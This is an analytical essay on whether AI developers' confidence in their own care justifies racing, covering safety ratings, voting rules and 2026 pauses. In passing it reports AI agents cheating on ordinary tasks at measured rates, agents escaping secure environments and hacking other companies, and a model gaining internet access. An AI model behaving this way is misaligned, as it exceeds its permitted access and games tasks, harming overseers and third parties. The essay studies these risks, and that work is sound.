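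How much first place in a safety rating should raise a developer's confidence depends on how accurate the rating is. Suppose a rating of five developers puts the safest one in first place half the time, and each of the others there one time in eight. Coming first would then raise a developer's chance of being the safest from 20 to 50 percent. Nobody knows whether the existing index is more or less accurate than this, because there has been no catastrophe to check it against.

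### Tests of models and records of incidents

Tests of the models themselves rely less on what companies choose to publish. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attempt to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. The estimated cost to an attacker of reliably defeating a model's safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted every attack tried, while those from xAI and Google did not.

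The security company Gray Swan also runs its own tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are the results for four models released in November 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
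| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

Both OpenAI models did much better than both Google models, and a tenfold difference between Astra and Neon is hard to put down to luck. But the two Google models, whose reports are dated six days apart, differ from each other more than Neon and Astra do. A founder who wants to claim that a company is careful, rather than that one of its models turned out well, needs results that hold across many models.

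These tests are much better evidence than a founder's opinion. A model that resists misuse is less likely to help a criminal with a weapon, but its resistance is weaker evidence that the company could control a system more capable than its makers. A low rate of cheating by an agent is better evidence of that, but it includes only the cheating that people can detect.

Developers' own test results deserve more caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what they report. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also told the institute that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. If the model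 had escaped during that period, the test would have finished too late to prevent it.

Real incidents are harder to game than tests. In the summer of 2026, the two developers at the top of the index both had serious ones. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents, like OpenAI's, got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. The index stopped taking evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July. These incidents don't show that lower-rated developers are safer, because those developers may run fewer or weaker agents, or may watch them less closely and miss what they do.

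Even with a complete record, it would take a long time to tell good developers from bad ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious escape each year and a careless one 20 percent. After five years, there is a 51 percent chance that the careless developer has had no more escapes than the careful one. Smaller incidents happen more often and would be better evidence, provided that every developer looked for them equally hard and reported them in the same way. Outside auditors could help with that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire some.

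### Who thinks safety is expensive

If outsiders can't directly measure how careful a developer is, its beliefs may offer a clue. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask which of two competing developers a third party should help to prevent a disaster. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. The third party can help one developer by lowering the price that developer pays for computing power.

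In one version, the developers differ only in their beliefs about how much safety a given amount of computing provides. One is correct, and the other thinks safety takes less computing than it does. The one that thinks safety takes more computing counts as "safety-conscious". Jensen and colleagues find that if the beliefs differ enough, giving extra computing power to the safety-conscious developer prevents more disasters than giving it to the rival. The extra power would make the rival more likely to win, and the rival would see little need to use it for safety.

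The rule doesn't always hold when the two beliefs are only moderately different, because helping the developer that thinks safety requires little sacrifice can then be better. The rule also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. It fails if each developer can cause one independently, which seems closer to the events of summer 2026. Jensen and colleagues checked the rule by computing many cases but did not prove it mathematically.

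Helping the more safety-conscious developer can also backfire if "safety-conscious" means thinking that a disaster would be worse. Helping the more worried developer then pressures its rival to cut corners to keep up. Helping the less worried one gives it a lead and some room to be careful, while its worried competitor won't cut safety as much to catch up. So in many cases, the best policy is to help the developer that fears disaster less. This weakens the case of founders who offer their fear of AI as the reason to trust them with it.

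A developer that thinks safety takes little work will also tend to think it has done enough, so its confidence in its own safety may be a bad sign. By this standard, Brockman's three-year forecast for solving safety should have worried Musk, and Anthropic's admission of ignorance in 2023 was more reassuring. But such admissions are easy to make. A better check is how a company spends its money, for example what share of its computing power goes to safety research, and whether it maintains that share when a rival catches up.

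Jensen and colleagues model a fixed set of competitors and leave entry and exit for later work. Their result is about whom to help once the race has begun, so it doesn't show that a worried founder should start a company.

### Influence without winning

The best case for an exception doesn't require the careful developer to win, or even to be much safer than its rivals. Its example might raise standards elsewhere, its research might make everyone's systems safer, and its advice might improve the law. Let *h* be the number of percentage points that all this takes off the risk, whoever wins. Entry then lowers the risk if

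*q* × *g* + *h* > *c*,

where *q* is again the newcomer's chance of taking a rival's place and *c* the race pressure it adds. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and a new company's research cuts it by a tenth for every developer. Then *h* is two points, which outweighs a *c* of one point even if the company never wins and *g* is zero.

This is a serious argument, and objections to the entry argument that address only *g* don't answer it. But founders can overrate their influence as easily as their care. The benefit also probably shrinks with each new company. The first safety framework gave others something to copy, and the fifth added much less. The three kinds of influence leave different evidence, so people can check them separately.

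If a developer sets norms, rivals should adopt its practices after it does, keep them when they become expensive, and do both where no law requires it. The record is mixed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy early, and five of the nine companies in the index now have safety frameworks. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that companies published and updated theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached, so legislators deserve part of the credit. One reviewer also judged that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". If that is right, Anthropic does influence its rivals, but in ways that can weaken their safety practices, and *h* can be negative.

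A sacrifice is a better test of leadership than a policy document, because a careless company is less likely to make one. In July, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported a pause only if others stopped at the same time, and that none had committed to going first. By December, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei had described steps that Anthropic took unilaterally. The claim that a careful developer leads by example will be stronger if rivals take similar steps within a few months, and weaker if they use the time to catch up.

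Research is easier to trace. Outsiders can ask which of a developer's safety methods its rivals use, and whether the rivals' models did better on independent tests after adopting them. They should also ask whether the work needed a company that builds frontier models. Anthropic has argued that some safety research does. That argument was probably more convincing when few other large models existed. Stanford HAI describes models with published weights as more competitive than ever, and academics can study those without building their own. A developer could also give outside researchers access to its best models. The new company contributes to *h* only what others would not have discovered without it, or would have discovered too late.

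People can check a developer's influence on law by comparing what it says in public with what it asks legislators to change. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Amodei has published a five-part proposal for AI legislation, as Mowshowitz reports, and Congress now has three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Anthropic and its rivals will have to say which provisions they accept. A developer's support for a rule is good evidence of sincerity if the rule would delay its own next model, but not if the rule would mainly burden competitors.

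It is harder to show that a law passed because of a particular company. Legislators' staff could say whose evidence changed the text, though they too would be guessing about what would have happened without that evidence. Founders could make this easier by writing down, before they raise money, which changes they expect to bring about, by when, and what result would lead them to stop.

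## Replacing each developer's own judgement with a shared one

A founder who writes down in advance what would make them stop still decides alone whether it has happened. Since people tend to overestimate how careful they are, a group might make such decisions better. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where any one of several well-meaning people could carry out or block a plan alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely.

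### Three ways to follow the principle

People can pool what they know before anyone acts. AI developers could, for example, show each other their test results and near misses. But someone who could act alone may not know who else could. Sharing information can also create the danger they want to avoid, as when a developer would have to explain a dangerous technique to discuss whether to use it. And some people still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

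Each developer can also correct its own estimates by assuming it is the most optimistic in the group, as a sensible bidder at an auction does. This requires no communication, but few people seem to manage it.

Developers can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A founder could remain certain that their company would be the safest and still not start it. This approach probably suits AI developers best, because they have disagreed for years about who is careful and show no sign of agreeing.

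In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The halt lasted until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming it. Because the halt applied to everyone, nobody had to work out whose laboratory was the most careful.

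### Which rule works best for five agents

Bostrom and colleagues compare several rules in their model of the unilateralist's curse. The table gives the average payoffs for five agents when the act has a true value of −1 or +1. The last column is for acts whose values follow a bell curve around zero, with the same spread as the agents' errors.

| Rule | Harmful act (−1) | Good act (+1) | Average over many acts |
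|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | −0.58 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| One arbitrary member decides | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | −0.08 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Everyone pools their estimates | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Everyone knows the true value | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Even an arbitrary rule, such as Bostrom and colleagues' example of letting the tallest person decide, is better than letting anyone act alone. The tallest person is no wiser than the others, but no more optimistic either. A majority vote does almost as well as pooling all the estimates, although each agent only has to say yes or no. The vote's result depends on the middle estimate, so one overly optimistic agent can't decide for everyone.

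Voting doesn't remove a bias that all the voters share. If every estimate is 0.5 too high, a majority of five agents approves the harmful act 17 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. That is still much lower than the 84 percent chance that at least one of the five would go ahead alone.

Voting corrects overplacement more easily, because each founder is biased in favour of a different company. Suppose five founders each think that only their own company would do good. All five companies start if each founder can decide alone, but if the founders vote on each company in turn, each is rejected four to one.

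When a real vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest an imagined one, in which each agent acts only if they think a majority would approve. If everyone predicts the vote correctly, the result is the same as a real majority vote. But the curse can return if agents predict wrongly. Suppose a majority is opposed, and each of five agents has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly predicting approval. The chance that at least one acts is then 23 percent. If each agent's chance of error is 20 percent, it rises to 67 percent.

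Bostrom and colleagues expect an imagined vote to help somewhat even when agents predict the others' votes poorly, provided the most optimistic agents realise they are unusually optimistic. Someone who knows nothing about the others' opinions can only guess from their own, and will usually conclude that most people agree with them. AI founders can make better guesses because their rivals and critics say a great deal in public.

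### Who should vote

An advantage of limiting a vote to those able to act is that they are often easy to identify. But people who thought it wrong to build AI mostly didn't acquire the money, staff and computers to do it, so a vote among developers leaves most of them out.

Suppose 20 people could each have founded an AI company, and the true value of founding one is −1. If their errors are the same as before, about three of them will wrongly think it a good idea and go ahead. If those three later vote on whether AI companies should exist, they will unanimously vote yes, although 17 of the original 20 were against.

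Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone competent to judge, or to everyone the decision affects. In their example, two of three agents favour a plan that almost all of the millions of people affected oppose. AI may be such a case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

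A wider group of voters may know less. Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version of their paper that outsiders can't vote sensibly on whether to publish a dangerous discovery unless someone tells them what it is. They suggest that the experts could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. This returns the decision to insiders, but it at least makes them consider other people's interests.

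There is also a case for denying a vote to some people who can act. If four of five nations promise to obey a vote and the fifth plans to ignore it unless it wins, the fifth wants influence over the others without giving up anything. An AI developer that wanted a vote on whether to pause but meant to keep going if it lost would be doing the same.

### Mavericks and cartels

The principle of conformity seems to imply that some people who were right should have acted differently. Following it might have led Galileo to stop promoting the idea that the earth goes round the sun. It might also have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong.

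Bostrom and colleagues reply that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. If the curse once helped by offsetting people's deference to authority, following the principle now could make matters worse unless that deference has faded. They think such deference may have faded a good deal in science since the Enlightenment.

The other objection, which appears only in the 2013 version, is that the principle may help groups that are already powerful. Suppose several mafia bosses run a cartel that any of them could destroy by leaving, and each believes the cartel serves the common good. If they follow the principle, the cartel lasts longer and everybody else is worse off. AI companies that coordinate to slow down could likewise use their meetings to keep out newcomers or protect their profits.

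Bostrom and colleagues again answer that the group should include outsiders. For AI, this is a good reason to prefer government limits to private agreements between developers. Government limits don't fully meet the objection, because large companies can also influence what governments decide.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI made a promise that could have corrected its own overconfidence. It wrote in its Charter, a statement of its principles, that it feared a competitive race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

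The promise is more generous than the entry argument because its wording doesn't require the rival to be safer than OpenAI. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, so the promise helps only if OpenAI can recognise a careful competitor.

Suppose OpenAI and one rival are equally likely to win, and a victory by either would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing each other adds one percentage point. If OpenAI stops, the risk falls from 21 to 20 percent. But if OpenAI wrongly believes that its own victory would carry only a 10 percent risk, it will expect stopping to raise the risk from 16 to 20 percent. It will then be tempted to decide that the rival isn't careful enough to qualify for its promise to stop. So OpenAI will find the promise hardest to keep when it underestimates its own risk, even though keeping it would make catastrophe less likely.

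The rivals would have to agree on who is careful, and the history of the field makes that unlikely. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, attributes the race towards ever more powerful models to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI could have strengthened the promise by naming an outside panel to decide whether a rival qualified.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. It remains on the Charter's web page, but Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI published a new set of principles in April 2026 that does not mention stepping aside. In the new document, OpenAI instead expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles from the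 document guide its work. OpenAI's leaders also spoke openly of the arrival of AGI when they released GPT-6 Astra in September. If they think OpenAI has reached AGI first, no rival can trigger the promise.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Musk, whose xAI is now SpaceXAI, responded that "Dario is right". Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

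A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, supported Coxon's warning about extinction. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

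Amodei's essay calls for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. It still describes Anthropic as a company that has tried to put caution before speed, but the proposal doesn't depend on that being true, because it would slow every leading American developer.

Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to each company, with their own desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This would partly replace a developer's view of itself, since outsiders could see problems that the company had missed or excused. But Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that bank regulators, to whom Amodei compares the evaluators, are effective only because the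 government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without such powers can tell a company it is being careless, but the company decides what to do about it.

Amodei still relies on self-assessment when he discusses China. He wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, less careful Chinese projects will pull ahead. This repeats the entry argument, with a country in place of a rival company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line, saying that the United States can't pause because China won't.

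The statements also invited doubts about motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for it to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise he would treat the appeal as a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Anthropic had already answered that kind of challenge, in a passage that Downes (2026) quotes at second hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that was missing.

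### Pauses, a delay and a lawsuit

Both companies have since slowed some of their work on their own. After its August pause, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI took these steps in response to evidence of its own mistakes. It didn't need to think itself safer than anyone else to do so, but it also decided when it was safe to start again.

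On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

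If that estimate is right, the delay matters mainly as an example for others. Anthropic still judges for itself how long to wait and whether to continue at all. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but a founder who overrates the company's care is less likely to reach that conclusion.

An agreement between the companies would rely less on each developer's own judgement, but it raises an antitrust problem. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Associated Press reported that month that chatbot subscribers had sued those three companies and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support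 for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

The subscribers' complaint is a legal version of the cartel objection. It doesn't depend on which company is safest, but it could make developers rely more on their own judgement, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to make safety decisions alone. A law that set the pace would largely avoid this problem, since companies would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

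### Why a shared limit needs no ranking

Developers can agree that a race is too fast while disagreeing about who should win it. In the earlier example, each of nine developers wrongly thinks itself ten percentage points safer than the rest, and hurrying adds eight points to the risk. Each puts the total risk at 26.9 percent. A limit that removed the hurry without changing anyone's chance of winning would lower every developer's estimate by eight points, to 18.9 percent, and the true risk by the same amount, from 28 percent to 20.

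A limit might take away the leader's lead, and the leader's opinion of itself would then matter again. Suppose one of the nine developers has a 50 percent chance of winning and expects a limit to reduce that to one in nine. It would still estimate the risk at 23 percent without the limit and 18.9 percent with it, so it should accept the limit. It would have reason to refuse if the limit reduced the risk from hurrying by less than about four percentage points, because it would then expect giving up its lead to add more risk than slowing down removed.

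OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards and says there is reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such standards could apply to every developer, however careful, but each would need to know that the others were following them.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Much of their answer also applies to companies. They explain that a promise isn't enough, because promises are easy to make and a government's intentions can change with its staff or with the power it gains. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help much either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from looking harmless, just as a careless developer benefits from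 a reputation for care.

Patell and Guest find deposits more promising. A state would hand over assets and lose them if it broke its word. If developers made such deposits, the amount needed would depend on how well inspectors could detect cheating. If breaking a limit is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors would catch it half the time, the deposit must be more than $20 billion. If they would catch it 90 percent of the time, just over $11 billion is enough. But the first company to build superintelligence might gain so much that no deposit could deter it.

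Inspectors would have to check that the systems they know about stay within the limit and that there are no others. Patell and Guest think the second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres. Methods for checking AI systems are still at an early stage, and states and companies will want to protect their secrets. But inspectors would not have to decide whether a developer has good intentions or a good safety culture, which is where ratings of developers are weakest.

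### When the least worried party can block a limit

If a limit needs everyone's consent, the member with the lowest opinion of it can block it for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. For AI, the party least worried about catastrophe is the most likely to think a limit unnecessary.

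A voting rule that doesn't require unanimity can help. In the earlier example, a worthwhile pause fails 58 percent of the time if all five developers must agree, 18 percent if four votes are enough, and 3 percent if three are enough. But the outvoted developers must then obey, or they will gain ground while the others slow down. A national government can force developers in its own country to obey, but no authority above the United States and China can force both countries to.

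*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing is slower but avoids the 15 percent risk of catastrophe that comes with winning by racing. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The paper's formulas then give these results.

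| Cost of losing control, compared with the benefit of winning safely | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Races whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Pauses if the other pauses, races if the other races |
| More than 8.9 times | Pauses whatever the other does |

A pause can therefore serve a state's own interests, and neither state has to think itself more careful than the other, since both run the same risk when they race. In the middle range, they mainly need mutual trust, which verification could provide.

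Reaching an agreement is harder when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time and losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because it has little hope of winning safely and might win by taking risks. An agreement would then have to offer the laggard something, such as a share of the benefits.

The paper assumes that both states see the same cost and leaves differing beliefs to later work. Its formulas suggest that if two equally capable states disagree, with one putting the cost at three times the benefit and the other putting it equal to the benefit, the less worried state races. The more worried state then races too, though it would have paused if its rival had.

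Nobody knows which range the United States and China are in. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American rush could provoke it to start. They want the United States to improve safety both alone and with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race.

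Negotiators could also ask the least worried government for less, though the agreements that are easiest to reach would do the least to slow the race. In his September essay, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest, followed by tests before release, possibly run by an international body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on systems that can develop better versions of themselves. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argues that a country would lose little of its advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast.
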